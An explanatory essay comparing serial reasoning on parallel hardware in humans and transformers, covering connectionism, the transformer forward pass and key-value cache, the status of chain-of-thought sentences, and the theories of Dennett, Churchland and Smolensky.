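# Serial reasoning in language on parallel distributed processing, in humans and transformers

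## What is serial reasoning on parallel hardware?

Serial reasoning is thinking in steps, where each step uses the result of the one before. People reason this way, often in words, when they do a sum in their heads or talk themselves through a decision. The brain does this with a network of billions of neurons that work in parallel. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, similarly combine serial reasoning with parallel computation. They write out their reasoning one word or piece of a word at a time, and producing each piece takes a large number of calculations, many of which a computer can do simultaneously.

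Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s about how serial reasoning relates to parallel processing in people. Language models raise the same question, and in them researchers can record the internal values and change the written steps. The question is whether a step such as "23 times 4 is 92", in the middle of a longer calculation, does some of the reasoning or only states what the parallel processing has already worked out.

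### Serial and parallel processing

A process is serial when its operations happen one after another, and parallel when many of them happen at once. The order in serial reasoning is partly habit and partly required by the problem. For example, most people who work out 23 times 14 in their heads multiply 23 by 10 to get 230, then 23 by 4 to get 92, and then add the two to get 322. Two people could do the two multiplications at the same time, but nobody can start the addition until both products are known.

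When a blot covers part of one letter in a word, readers can identify it from the other letters, even if each of those is smudged too. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, took cases like this as their model of the mind. In the opening chapter, written with Geoffrey Hinton, they grant that thought looks sequential over seconds and minutes, as ideas come, seem promising and give way to others, with a change of state perhaps two or three times a second. But they argue that a serial account fails within each state, because neurons are too slow to carry out, one at a time, the vast number of tiny steps needed to recognise even a single word. Extra clues also help people recognise things faster, whereas they would slow a serial machine by giving it more to check.

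They conclude that thought has a serial structure at large scales and a parallel one at small scales, much as atoms combine with one another while having parts of their own. The argument from speed is a good one against serial processing within a state, but it leaves open what links the states together.

### Distributed representations

Parallel distributed processing is computation by many simple units working at once, with knowledge stored in the strengths of the connections between them. Each unit has a level of activity, called its activation, and each connection has a strength, called its weight, which may be positive or negative. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the basic rule is that one unit's influence on another equals the first unit's activation times the weight of the connection. Each unit adds up the influences it receives.

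The simplest way to make a network stand for things is to give each thing a unit of its own. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. In a distributed representation each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Rumelhart and McClelland's book has a toy example with four units that respond to what a person sees:

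| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight of a rose | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Sight of a steak | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The whole row represents the rose. Unit 4 is +1 for both objects, so it cannot mean "rose" or "steak" by itself. Unit 1 has different values for the two, but if a third object also set it to +1, that value would no longer identify a single object.

These four units connect to four more, which represent smells. The second smell unit should read −1 for a rose and +1 for a steak. Weights of −0.5, +0.5, 0 and 0 from the four sight units produce these values. The rose gives (+1 × −0.5) + (−1 × +0.5) = −1, and the steak gives (−1 × −0.5) + (+1 × +0.5) = +1. The other smell units work in the same way. The same sixteen weights serve both objects, and the network keeps no copy of either pattern. If the third sight unit fails and reads 0, the rose still produces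 the right sign on every smell unit, though two of the four values are weaker.

The sums come out this cleanly because the two sight patterns are uncorrelated. Similar patterns affect each other's results, which can cause mistakes but can also let a network apply what it has learned about one thing to a similar thing.

Hinton and colleagues see distributed representations as a way to implement more abstract schemes, in which a mind stores facts or follows rules, in a parallel network, rather than as a rival to those schemes. They add that the network will have properties of its own that the abstract scheme captures only roughly.

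### Virtual machines

A virtual machine is a machine defined by its operations at one level of description and implemented by a different machine underneath. A familiar example is the Java Virtual Machine, which runs a great deal of ordinary software. *Chapter 1. Introduction* of Oracle's specification defines it as an abstract computing machine with its own instruction set and memory areas. The specification assumes no particular hardware or operating system, and engineers can implement the machine in software, in the low-level code inside a processor, or directly in silicon. The first prototype ran as software on a handheld device, and later versions run on phones, desktops and servers.

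A running Java program can be described in terms of the virtual machine or the physical device. The virtual machine might be adding two whole numbers, while a description of the device would be about voltages and would differ from one device to the next. Both descriptions are true of the same event, and both are useful, since a programmer with a wrong total usually needs the description of the virtual machine and an engineer with a faulty chip needs the physical one.

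One system can therefore be serial at one level and parallel at another. Researchers have long run parallel networks as programs on conventional serial computers, which gives a parallel machine on serial hardware. Two accounts of human thought propose the reverse, a serial virtual machine on a parallel brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls his the Joycean machine, and the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky calls his the conscious rule interpreter. The comparison with Java is limited because the Java machine has a published specification that anyone can check a device against, and the brain has none. Anyone who claims to find a virtual machine in the brain therefore has to show that the higher-level description is justified.

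### One cycle of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Earlier language networks were mostly recurrent, meaning they processed a text one word at a time and updated an internal memory at each word. A transformer compares all the words of a text with one another directly and in parallel (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, 2025 entry on transformers).

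Suppose a model has to continue the text "What is 23 times 14? 23 times 10 is 230. 23 times 4 is". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, write the starting vector at position $i$ as the sum of two parts, one for which token it is and one for where it stands:

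$$x_i^{(0)} = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i)$$

The vectors then go through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer begins with attention, the step that moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the model computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ by multiplying them together entry by entry and adding up, and scales the result by the length $d$ of the key:

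$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The model computes the weighted sum of the values at all positions, multiplies it by another set of learned numbers, and adds the result to the vector at position $i$. In the example, the last position, which holds the word "is", might give most of its weight to "23" and "4". Each layer runs several such comparisons, called heads, in parallel. In a model that generates text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

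The second half of the layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a learned matrix, sets negative results to zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original vector. The next layer takes the updated vectors as input. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the values computed along the way are called activations. A forward pass is parallel across positions and serial across layers, and the fixed number of layers limits what a single pass can compute.

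After the final layer, the model uses only the vector at the last position to predict the next token. It converts this vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, a step that *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes as the reverse of the original conversion of tokens into vectors. Here, "92" might get a probability of 0.97, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Software then draws one token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that the forward computation is deterministic. Randomness enters only when the token is drawn, and a system that always picks the most probable token involves no randomness.

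The new token joins the end of the text and the cycle starts again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the loop in one line. If $S_k$ is the text after $k$ cycles and $\mathcal{M}$ is the model together with the draw, then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means "with the following added at the end". Whatever a forward pass has computed, the text grows by a single token.

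### The cache

The model stores the keys and values of all earlier positions in a key-value cache so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. A new token cannot change these keys and values because positions never draw on what comes after them. The model reads the user's text in one parallel pass that fills the cache, then processes one new token at a time, reading the cache and adding to it. According to *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026), the computation for each new token grows in proportion to the length of the text with the cache, and with the square of the length without it.

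The cache looks like a private memory that runs alongside the written text. In one respect it is no such thing. Magarshak (2026), in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, states the point as a lemma: for a model with fixed weights and a deterministic forward pass, the keys and values at position $i$ are a function of the tokens up to $i$,

$$KV_i = F_{\mathcal{M}}(t_1, \ldots, t_i)$$

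Every operation in the pass is deterministic, so the same tokens and weights always give the same values, and anyone who deletes the cache can rebuild it from the text. In a model with 80 layers, 64 heads per layer, and key and value vectors of 128 numbers each per head, each token adds about 1.3 million numbers to the cache. Yet on fluent English those numbers add on average at most about 3.3 to 4.3 bits of new information, because that is how much the next token adds for a model that predicts the text well.

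Levy and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an analogy. A person sits in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, and every ten seconds they lose all memory of having been there. In each interval, they may read the board and add one word. Anything they need in the next interval has to be on the board.

The analogy correctly describes the information available to the model, but it can mislead about how much computation has already been done. Some of the cached values at a position come from deep layers, which have combined many tokens, and later positions read those values directly. When the model then adds 230 and 92, it can use the digits and whatever earlier passes computed at those positions but did not write down. The tokens and the weights determine all of these results, but a human reader would not find them in the text.

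### What a trace sentence might be

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its answer and reads back as it continues. The model produces it by the same cycle as any other text. Developers first elicited traces by giving examples or telling the model to think step by step, and later trained models to write them unprompted. Traces often improve the answers. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) treats this as agreed and says the dispute is over what explains it. The improvement could come from what the sentences say, from the path that the activations take, or from the extra rounds of computation that a longer text allows. The paper favors the second explanation, but the others remain open. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes the trace as a public record that later passes can reuse, but notes that its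 content may be wrong and that later computation may not use it.

For a single sentence of a trace, say "23 times 4 is 92", there are three candidate descriptions.

The sentence may only report the processing. The activations have already arrived at 92, and the calculation would continue in the same way if the sentence were different. On this view, the sentence is a redescription of what the distributed states are already doing, and it has no effect on the process.

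The written reasoning may be a stored state that later processing uses. Its tokens then affect what follows, as marks on a whiteboard do, but not necessarily through their meaning in English. Levy and colleagues imagine a procedure that adds ten to every number before writing it down and subtracts ten when reading it back. It would write "102" for 92 and still reach the right answer, but anyone who read its notes as ordinary arithmetic would misunderstand them.

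Or the sentence may be a representation whose content helps determine what the system does next. In that case, the model goes on to 322 because the sentence means that 23 times 4 is 92. Sentences of this kind would form a second level of representation above the activations.

The third description includes the second, since a sentence's content can affect later processing only if that processing uses the sentence. The first is compatible with either of the others if we drop its claim that the sentence contributes nothing to the reasoning, because a sentence can be both an accurate report and a premise. All three descriptions could equally apply to the words a person says silently halfway through the same sum.

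## How does Dennett get a serial stream from a parallel brain?

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett argues that people learn to think serially, largely by talking to themselves. In his account, the brain is a collection of parallel circuits with nothing in charge, and habits of self-directed speech sometimes make it behave like a machine that does one thing after another. He calls this the Joycean machine, after the stream of consciousness in James Joyce's novels. He presents it in chapters 7 to 9 as part of a theory of consciousness, but one can accept his account of how serial thinking works without accepting his views about what experience is.

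### Specialists with no overseer

Chapter 9 describes the many specialised circuits that people share with other animals, for jobs such as ducking, grasping, throwing and recognising faces. Many of these circuits are active in parallel, and some are used for tasks they did not evolve for, such as reading.

Dennett argues that control has to come from the specialists themselves, not from an inner observer who inspects their results at a central point and decides what to do. He calls the picture with an inner observer the Cartesian Theater. He rejects it because the observer would have to perceive, understand and choose, which are the abilities a theory of the mind is supposed to explain. At any moment a temporary coalition of specialists has the most influence over what the person thinks and does, and the stream is serial because one coalition displaces another.

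In chapter 7, Dennett discusses a weakness of this arrangement, which is that the coalition that wins may not be the one with the useful information. He borrows Plato's comparison of the mind to an aviary, whose owner has all the birds but still has to get hold of the right one when he wants it. Similarly, a person can know how to get out of a difficulty but fail to think of it in time.

### A wire made of speech

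Dennett admits that his story about how people came to solve this problem is speculative and deliberately oversimplified. He imagines early humans with a rudimentary language who ask one another for help when they are stuck. Hearing a request tends to make a person say whatever he knows. One day somebody asks for help when nobody else is around, hears his own request, and answers it.

Asking yourself a question can help even when your brain already holds the answer, if one circuit has the information, another could use it, and no nerve pathway connects them. Saying the answer aloud sends the information out through the mouth and back in through the ears, so other circuits can pick it up. Dennett calls this a "virtual wire". Speaking under your breath would also work, as would speaking silently, which keeps the loop without the muscles or ears and is private.

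Silent self-talk keeps the limits of conversation. It is slow, it deals with one topic at a time, and at first it could express only what the language could, so a speaker who could say fifty things to other people could say the same fifty to himself. This inheritance helps explain why deliberate thought is narrow. If inner speech descends from conversation, we should expect it to be serial even though the brain works in parallel.

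Drawing can form the same kind of loop as speech. Dennett imagines a cave dweller who idly scratches two parallel lines on the floor. The lines remind him of the banks of a river he has to cross later, so he remembers to take a rope.

The closest Dennett comes to a real case is an anecdote about a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. When such a patient feels a pencil with the left hand, the information goes to the right hemisphere, which usually cannot control speech. In the anecdote, the patient digs the point into his palm. Some pain fibres run to the left hemisphere, which uses this clue to start guessing aloud whether the object is a pen or a pencil. The right hemisphere hears the guesses and helps with a frown or a smile. The hemispheres thus exchange information through signals that leave the brain and return,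 in place of the cut connection. Dennett warns that researchers who hoped for such evidence may have embellished the story. Even if it is accurate, an intact brain may have less need of such detours.

### How the habits spread

Dennett treats these tricks as memes, the biologist Richard Dawkins's word for units of culture that people copy from one another, such as tunes, catchphrases and ways of making pots. Children learn habits of thought through imitation, encouragement and disapproval, and later through explicit instruction. A pupil whose teacher keeps asking "What are you doing?" and "Why are you doing that?" may start asking himself the same questions.

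Dennett supposes that the physical change is in the strength of a vast number of connections between neurons. Together these small changes give the brain new large-scale habits. The changes differ from one brain to the next, since no two people have the same wiring. He suspects that writing and diagrams matter too, because they hold what memory cannot. Most people, for example, would want paper to add two ten-digit numbers. If he is right, people in societies without writing may run a noticeably different virtual machine.

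Dennett also allows that some of these habits survive only because they are good at spreading. He considers that the whole machine might be a kind of parasite that does nothing for its hosts, though he thinks this unlikely.

### What "virtual" means

In chapter 7 Dennett explains the word with a mime who pretends to have his arm in plaster. If the mime is good, anyone can see that his movements are restricted in almost the same way as those of someone with a real cast, even though there is no plaster. Similarly, in Dennett's view, human thinking often follows a serial pattern even though evolution never built a serial processor into the brain.

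Dennett means the von Neumann machine, the design behind almost every conventional computer, in which data and instructions pass one at a time through a very small workspace. He thinks it resembles conscious thought for a historical reason. Alan Turing, whose work led to the design, started from the steps a mathematician takes when calculating: find the rule that applies, apply it, write down the result, look at it, and decide what to do next. The serial computer is a tidied-up version of that activity. A serial computer imitating a parallel network ten channels wide takes at least ten times as long as the network itself, and Dennett thinks the brain is also inefficient at imitating a serial machine.

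He is careful to say "more-or-less serial", and the differences he lists are large:

| | Von Neumann machine | Joycean machine |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the next step | A fixed cycle that fetches the next instruction | Learned associations that make useful sequences more likely |
| Memory | A reliable store, separate from the processor | The same tissue that does the processing, with help from rehearsal, rhymes and paper |
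| How a program gets in | The computer copies it from a disk | Training, imitation and repeated self-directed speech |
| Shared code | A machine language common to all machines of a type | None |

Despite so many differences, the comparison still holds in at least one respect, the level of explanation. Dennett thinks a map of a person's neurons would be no more help in understanding what the person does in long division than voltages are to a programmer trying to find out why a total is wrong.

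Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, restates the idea with more emphasis on what a virtual thing does. His example is the virtual glue that the computer scientist Donald Knuth invented for the typesetting program TeX. The program puts glue between words and stretches the line until it fits the margins, so that the extra space falls in the right places. The glue consists entirely of its effects on the layout, and Dennett holds that anyone who proposes a virtual machine in the brain must likewise say what it causes.

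The later paper also acknowledges more openly how little anyone knows about the implementation. A computer's memory consists of identical, synchronized components with fixed addresses, while neurons differ from one another and have no common clock. Knuth's layers of software have no obvious counterpart in the brain. Dennett calls the proposal "a very promising hunch", supported by the fact that virtual machines exist elsewhere. This description is reasonable, because the existence of virtual glue shows that the idea is coherent but is not evidence that brains contain anything similar.

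### How words compete before anyone speaks

If inner speech directs thought, something has to produce the inner speech, and that may seem to require an overseer again. In Chapter 8, Dennett tries to explain how inner speech can be produced without one.

Dennett starts from a model by the psycholinguist Pim Levelt. In it, a component called the Conceptualizer decides on a message and passes it to the Formulator, which finds the words and the grammar. Dennett objects that the message must already be in some form before the Formulator can work on it. If that form is as detailed as a sentence, most of the composing is done before the Formulator starts, and we still have to explain how the Conceptualizer did it.

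Dennett's alternative is a competition among what he calls demons, a computing term for small processes that wait for a particular pattern and act when it occurs. Word-demons propose sounds, phrases and whole sentences in parallel. Content-demons, which carry what the person currently perceives and wants, strengthen some candidates and weaken others. In his example, a man wants to insult somebody. The candidates include "You big meany!", "Read any good books lately?" and a threat to knock the other man's teeth out. He says "Your feet are too big!", which wins by default. No part of him had decided beforehand to mention feet. Most candidates disappear without his noticing them. People rarely rehearse a few finalists silently, and they do so mainly when a wrong word would have serious consequences.

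In Dennett's model, a candidate sentence may change to suit what a person has in mind, but what he has in mind may also shift towards a phrase that happens to be available. Finding the words can therefore be part of settling the message, whereas in Levelt's model the message is complete before the sentence expresses it. If Dennett is right, not every inner sentence reports a finished thought.

The evidence for Dennett's account is mixed. He cites an experiment by the psychologist Tony Marcel on a man with blindsight, a condition in which people can respond to things they say they cannot see. Marcel asked the man to report each flash of light by saying yes, pressing a button and blinking, all at once. Sometimes the man blinked without saying yes or pressing the button. A single inner decision to report the flash should have produced all three responses. This is suggestive, but it comes from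 one patient with brain damage. Levelt, however, reviewed experiments on whether the availability of a word affects the message, and they found no sign that it does. Dennett accepts this as excellent negative evidence, but replies that the speakers had very narrow tasks, such as describing a picture as fast as possible, which may have left no room for the effect.

In a footnote, he also offers a fallback, that perhaps words affect the message only when a person explicitly talks to himself and then forms an opinion about what he has said. This may be the most important point in the chapter for serial reasoning. Levelt's model allows for it because the model includes a path by which speakers monitor their own speech. Dennett's account of the Joycean machine could therefore hold even if the pandemonium theory of word choice fails. The machine needs sentences to influence later thinking, and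 they can do that even if an orderly process composed them.

Dennett (2001), in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, proposes that competition can produce a sensible sequence of thoughts because each winner changes the odds for the contents that follow. A run of winners can then act as a temporary executive, a coalition that controls later competitions. When someone multiplies 23 by 14, for example, the thought "23 times 4 is 92" would make adding 230 more likely to come next. The 2018 paper compares this to electrical generators linked in parallel, which hold a steadier frequency than any of them would alone. Engineers attribute this to a "virtual governor", although the system contains no such device.

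These descriptions cover a result but not how the odds change. In chapter 9, Dennett turns to computer models of thinking for worked-out mechanisms. In John Anderson's ACT*, many if-then rules respond to the contents of a shared working memory, and when several apply, fixed principles determine which one is used. For example, a more specific rule beats a more general one, and a rule that serves the current goal takes priority. Another program, Soar, treats a deadlock between rules as a new problem to solve and stores the solution as a new rule.

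Dennett finds such models too idealised, but he values them because people can build and run them. He also points out that their diagrams avoid a difficulty by putting working memory and long-term memory in separate boxes, whereas in the brain both seem to use the whole cortex. The same network must hold a thought that changes within a second and knowledge that lasts for decades, and he considers this the largest remaining problem in uniting the two kinds of theory.

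### What the machine is good for

A parallel brain is very good at recognising a face or catching a ball, but much worse at staying with a problem that has many steps. Dennett quotes the political scientist Howard Margolis, who observes that people cannot easily keep their attention on a single problem for more than a few tens of seconds. To get round this, they mull for a while and then describe to themselves where they have got to. Repeating the description fixes it in memory, so the next stretch of mulling can start from there. The sentence then stores information as well as carrying it from one part of the brain to another. For example, someone multiplying 23 by 14 might mutter "230" while working out 23 times 4, which keeps the number available for the addition.

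In Dennett's account, self-reminding also lets people carry out plans that take months, such as farming or building, and self-monitoring helps them catch their own mistakes. Both depend on solving the problem of the aviary, which is how to bring up the right thought next. Dennett claims only a modest success rate for inner speech. Most sequences of it are not reliable procedures, and they need only do better than chance.

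Dennett gives inner sentences specific functions, but in chapter 7 he argues for those functions mainly from everyday observation and evolutionary plausibility. Keith Frankish later developed a related idea into a theory of a layered mind.

### Churchland's objection

The philosopher Paul Churchland agrees with much of this picture but thinks Dennett should drop the virtual machine. He first criticised the idea in a 1995 book. Densmore and Dennett (1999) defended it in *The Virtues of Virtual Machines*, and Churchland (1999) replied in the same issue of *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* with *Densmore and Dennett on virtual machines and consciousness*. Neither side changed its position, and Churchland criticised the idea again in a 2002 essay, reprinted in *Neurophilosophy at Work* (Churchland, 2007). Dennett replied again in 2005.

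The essay relies on recurrent networks. In a feedforward network, activity runs one way, from input to output, and a given input always gets the same response. A recurrent network also has connections that carry activity back to earlier layers, which give it memory and let it recognise and produce sequences. Brains have many such connections. Churchland concludes that a brain can handle a tune, a puppy's gait or a mathematical proof without an added serial machine.

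He cites two artificial examples, a recurrent network that Cottrell and Tsung trained to add pairs of multi-digit numbers and one that Elman trained to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a simplified language. Churchland insists that these networks are literal adders and parsers, not virtual ones, because no underlying general-purpose computer is running a program.

His other main argument is a dilemma. Only a machine that already works like a von Neumann computer can load software. The brain does not work like one, so it cannot become one by loading software, and if it did work like one, it would not need to become one. He adds that a von Neumann machine is a way of organising hardware, not software that can be loaded.

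The dilemma is a good objection to Dennett's vocabulary. Words like "install" and "software" suggest a quick transfer of code, and Churchland is right that learning is nothing like that. A physics student who takes a perfect copy of Newton's laws into the exam will still fail without months of learning to use them. But Dennett had said in 1991 that brains share no code and that training installs the software. Churchland recognises this, and restates the proposal as the claim that some human brain happened to develop a pattern of connections that supported step-by-step, rule-respecting thought. He gives no reason to think this could not have happened. Richard Rorty, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, read it in much the same way, as saying that culture gradually retrains a network, which changes the description of what the brain does but not the description of its anatomy.

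The point about hardware is weaker, because a way of organising hardware can itself run as software, as the Java Virtual Machine does on some phones. Dennett does concede in another footnote that purists may find his use of "virtual machine" too broad.

Calling the trained networks literal adders doesn't settle much either. Dennett can agree that they really add, since a virtual machine does real work too. He argues for a second description because it captures what differently wired brains have in common. Two children who have learned column addition have different connection strengths but go through the same steps, and either will get 32 for 27 plus 15 if they forget to carry. An account of one child's neurons would not explain why the other makes the same mistake. This leaves open whether such a description is more than a convenient way of talking.

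Churchland's best argument, the one from recurrence, shows that serial order as such cannot come from culture, because animals without language produce and follow ordered sequences all the time. Dennett's chapters sometimes read as though it did. The return connections also cast some doubt on the virtual wire, which is useful only where circuits lack an internal route to one another. A brain full of return pathways may have fewer such gaps than Dennett's account requires.

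But recurrence does not explain which sequences a person runs through. Churchland himself says that this depends on what the network is exposed to while it learns. Cottrell and Tsung's network could add because they trained it to, and a child can do column addition because somebody taught her. Dennett's theory is largely about that teaching and the habit of self-prompting it produces. A recurrent brain could be what the Joycean machine runs on.

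Dennett's 2018 paper gives the example of psychologists who routinely tell volunteers to press one button when they hear a tone and another when they hear a click. After a little practice, the volunteers do it. Dennett describes this as setting up a temporary virtual machine in the cortex. The networks in Churchland's essay each learned one task through training, and nobody could have given them a new one by describing it. People can learn a task from a description only because they have spent years learning a language, which fits Churchland's view of learning. But once they have the language, a sentence can reorganise what they do within minutes, and recurrent connections alone do not explain how.

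Churchland thinks that consciousness comes with recurrent wiring and has existed for at least fifty million years, whereas Dennett thinks the human kind is a recent product of culture. Churchland does grant that culture has profoundly changed what people are conscious of. Someone could agree with him about consciousness and still accept the Joycean machine as an account of deliberate reasoning. Churchland does not show that inner sentences have no effect, nor does Dennett show that they carry information that could not have travelled by another route. Evidence for the virtual wire would have to come from cases where a person has information but cannot use it until they put it into words.

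## How does Smolensky's network follow rules one at a time?

Dennett and Churchland hold that learning changes the strengths of connections in the brain, but neither explains how a network could take in a sentence and act on it. Smolensky (1987), in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, proposed a mechanism. The network stores rules as sentences, retrieves one in response to the current situation, and carries it out using the part that processes language. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, included this mechanism in a general theory of how symbols relate to connectionist networks, the parallel networks of simple units that Rumelhart and McClelland studied.

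### Two virtual machines

Smolensky begins with knowledge that a society puts into words, such as scientific laws, statutes and an organisation's procedures. Putting knowledge into words makes it public, so different people can check whether a conclusion follows from it, and beginners can act on it with little experience. Someone who follows such instructions step by step is using what he calls the conscious rule interpreter, a virtual machine that runs programs written in ordinary language. Like Dennett, he sees the serial computer as a faster and more reliable version of this human activity. That would explain why programs made of explicit rules are good models of novices solving physics problems.

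Smolensky's "intuitive processor" is the virtual machine behind everything people do without consciously applying rules. This includes perception, practised movement, fluent speech and an expert's sense of what to try next, and presumably all animal behaviour. As people become skilled, the intuitive processor takes over work from the rule interpreter. Dual-process theorists make a similar distinction between Type 2 and Type 1 processing.

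Smolensky rejects the assumption, held by most cognitive scientists of the time, that the two machines run the same kind of program. On that view, a physicist who sees the answer at once is still applying rules one after another, about the same concepts as the novice's rules, but quickly and unconsciously. He points out that AI systems built on this assumption were brittle, that experts often could not put what they knew into rules, and that researchers had learned almost nothing about the brain from it. He admits that these problems are reasons to try something else and do not refute the assumption. He calls his preference for networks a hunch and expects testing it properly to take at least a decade.

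In Smolensky's alternative, the intuitive processor is a network with distributed representations. Each unit stands for something finer than a concept, which may have no everyday name. For example, one unit in Rumelhart and McClelland's model of English past tenses might respond to a rounded sound between a front sound and a back sound. Smolensky calls a description in terms of consciously used concepts the conceptual level, and one in terms of units the subconceptual level. He places the subconceptual level somewhere between neurons and concepts, because the units lack some properties of neurons, such as a position in space and multiple types of signal.

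Smolensky builds the rule interpreter out of the same network that handles intuition. He sees several problems with using two modules instead, a program for rules and a network for intuition. The modules would need some way to communicate, and it is unclear how a skill could move from one to the other with practice. A perfect rule-following module also would not explain why people make mistakes in logic.

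### The loop

Understanding one's native language is itself an intuitive skill, and the design depends on this. A network with that skill and a memory can use sentences to control what it does next.

Suppose a colleague teaches a new employee to use the office coffee machine by telling her, "If the red light is on, empty the tray," and "If the tray is empty, press start." Each sentence produces a pattern of activity in her network, and learning adjusts the connections so that the pattern can occur again. When she is not thinking about a rule, it exists only as a disposition of the connections to recreate its pattern.

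The next morning she sees the red light, which activates the part of a stored pattern that represents "the red light is on". The memory is content-addressable, so a fragment of a stored item is enough to retrieve all of it. The active units activate the others through their connections until the whole rule is active, including "empty the tray". Rumelhart and McClelland's toy network produced the smell of a rose from the sight of it in a similar way.

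Smolensky observes that, at this point, it is as if an instructor had just spoken the rule aloud. The language system interprets the words "empty the tray" in the computing sense, executing the procedure they describe, so she empties the tray. The new situation produces a new pattern, which matches the condition of the other rule, and the cycle repeats with "press start".

Each action changes the situation, and the network uses the new situation to retrieve the next rule. It contains no list of steps and no marker of how far she has got. Retrieving rules this way could solve Dennett's problem of the aviary, at least for knowledge that comes with a statement of when to use it.

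Smolensky acknowledges that in 1987 nobody could build the step in which the network understands the sentence. He says that connectionist systems did not interpret rules, with one notable exception, a network that David Touretzky and Geoffrey Hinton had described in 1985. His proposal was a sketch of what a network could do if somebody solved the problem of language. Large language models can now follow written instructions, and they generate text in a cycle that resembles the one he proposed.

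### Why one rule at a time

Retrieving each rule is a parallel process in which many units act on one another at once. Smolensky attributes the serial order to the language system, which can carry out only one verbal instruction at a time. The memory therefore has to retrieve a single item at a time, which it is able to do.

Smolensky starts from the fact that people follow one instruction at a time and does not explain why they do. Dennett's derivation of inner speech from conversation could supply a reason. Smolensky's "rules" can be in any notation a person has learned to interpret, including music. Pianists learn to read several notes at once, so a pianist whose memory can retrieve several musical rules together might be able to apply them together. If Smolensky is right, the limit comes from how people read a particular notation and should be weaker for notations they can read in parallel.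 Dennett's account does not make this prediction. Smolensky offers the idea as a suggestion and cites no experiment.

Smolensky is most pleased with how his network chooses a rule. ACT*, the model that Dennett discussed, relies on fixed principles, while Smolensky's network chooses intuitively, because its memory quickly retrieves the stored rule that best fits the whole situation. It can retrieve a rule even when none fits well. If the light on the coffee machine is orange, the employee may still think of the rule about the red light, whereas a conventional program would apply no rule because no condition holds. This is often useful, but the network will sometimes retrieve the wrong rule.

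The two kinds of processing can also check each other. In Smolensky's example of a system working on a mathematical proof, the intuitive processor suggests goals and steps, which avoids a long search through every possible move, and the rule interpreter tests whether each step is valid. He adds that rules might make learning faster. A teacher can tell an ordinary network that its answer was wrong but not which rule it broke, so the network has to spread the error over all its connections.

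### Awareness and stable patterns

People are usually aware of a rule while they are learning to use it, and much less aware of it once they are skilled. Smolensky explains this by hypothesizing that the contents of consciousness are the patterns of activity that stay stable for a relatively long time, on the order of 100 milliseconds. A retrieved rule has to stay active while the language system carries it out, so it lasts long enough to be conscious. Once practice has built connections that lead straight from the situation to the action, no pattern needs to last that long, and the person has no conscious rule to report.

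A year later Smolensky weakened the claim. He dropped the figure, added that the pattern must also extend over a large region of the network, and called the condition necessary but not sufficient. The change was wise, because a brain may well hold many stable patterns that nobody is aware of. Neither paper tests the hypothesis.

Both refer readers to a chapter on schemata and sequential thought that Smolensky wrote with Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton for the second volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). A schema is a set of expectations about a familiar kind of thing, such as a kitchen. The four researchers asked people to describe imagined rooms using a list of 40 features, then built a network with one unit for each feature and connections based on the answers. When they specified a room with a ceiling and an oven, the network settled into a state that also included a coffee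 cup and a coffee pot, but no fireplace or computer. The network had no unit for "kitchen", and its kitchen schema was only the tendency of the units for those features to become active together. In this account, a thought is a state that the network settles into, and a train of thought is a series of such states.

### S-knowledge and P-knowledge

Smolensky distinguishes two forms that knowledge of a task can take in a network. Both consist of connection strengths.

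| | S-knowledge | P-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| What the connections do | Recreate a stored rule, which the language system then carries out | Turn the input directly into the output |
| How many constraints apply at once | One rule at a time | Very many |
| Dependence on context | Slight | Strong |
| How people acquire it | Quickly, for example by reciting the rule | Slowly, through practice in many different contexts |

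The dependence on context explains why many young children say "went" correctly, then switch for a while to "goed" or even "wented". It would be strange for a child to lose "went" if she had stored it as a rule for the past tense of "go". In a network, the connections that produce "went" have to work alongside those for every other verb. They are strong enough to produce it while the child knows only a few verbs, most of them irregular. As she learns many regular verbs, the connections that produce "-ed" become strong, and "went" returns only after much more practice.

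In his response to the commentaries in the 1988 article, Smolensky describes a case that involves both forms. An English speaker learns special rules for pronouncing Q and X in Chinese names. When the speaker reads English text, P-knowledge turns letters into sounds without any rules. The letters in a name such as "Qin" are so unlike English that the intuitive processor takes longer to settle, which gives the slower rule interpreter time to retrieve the rule about Q. With practice, the connections adapt until the intuitive processor settles on the right sound before the rule interpreter can retrieve the rule.

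Smolensky predicts from this that at first the reader should notice himself using the rule, his reading should follow a measurably different time course, and he should do worse if he has to think about something else. He should also make many more mistakes if the new rules concern letters that English readers already pronounce in a wide range of contexts, for example if T sounded like D, because the familiar sound would come too quickly for him to apply the rule. Smolensky does not report that anyone had tested these predictions.

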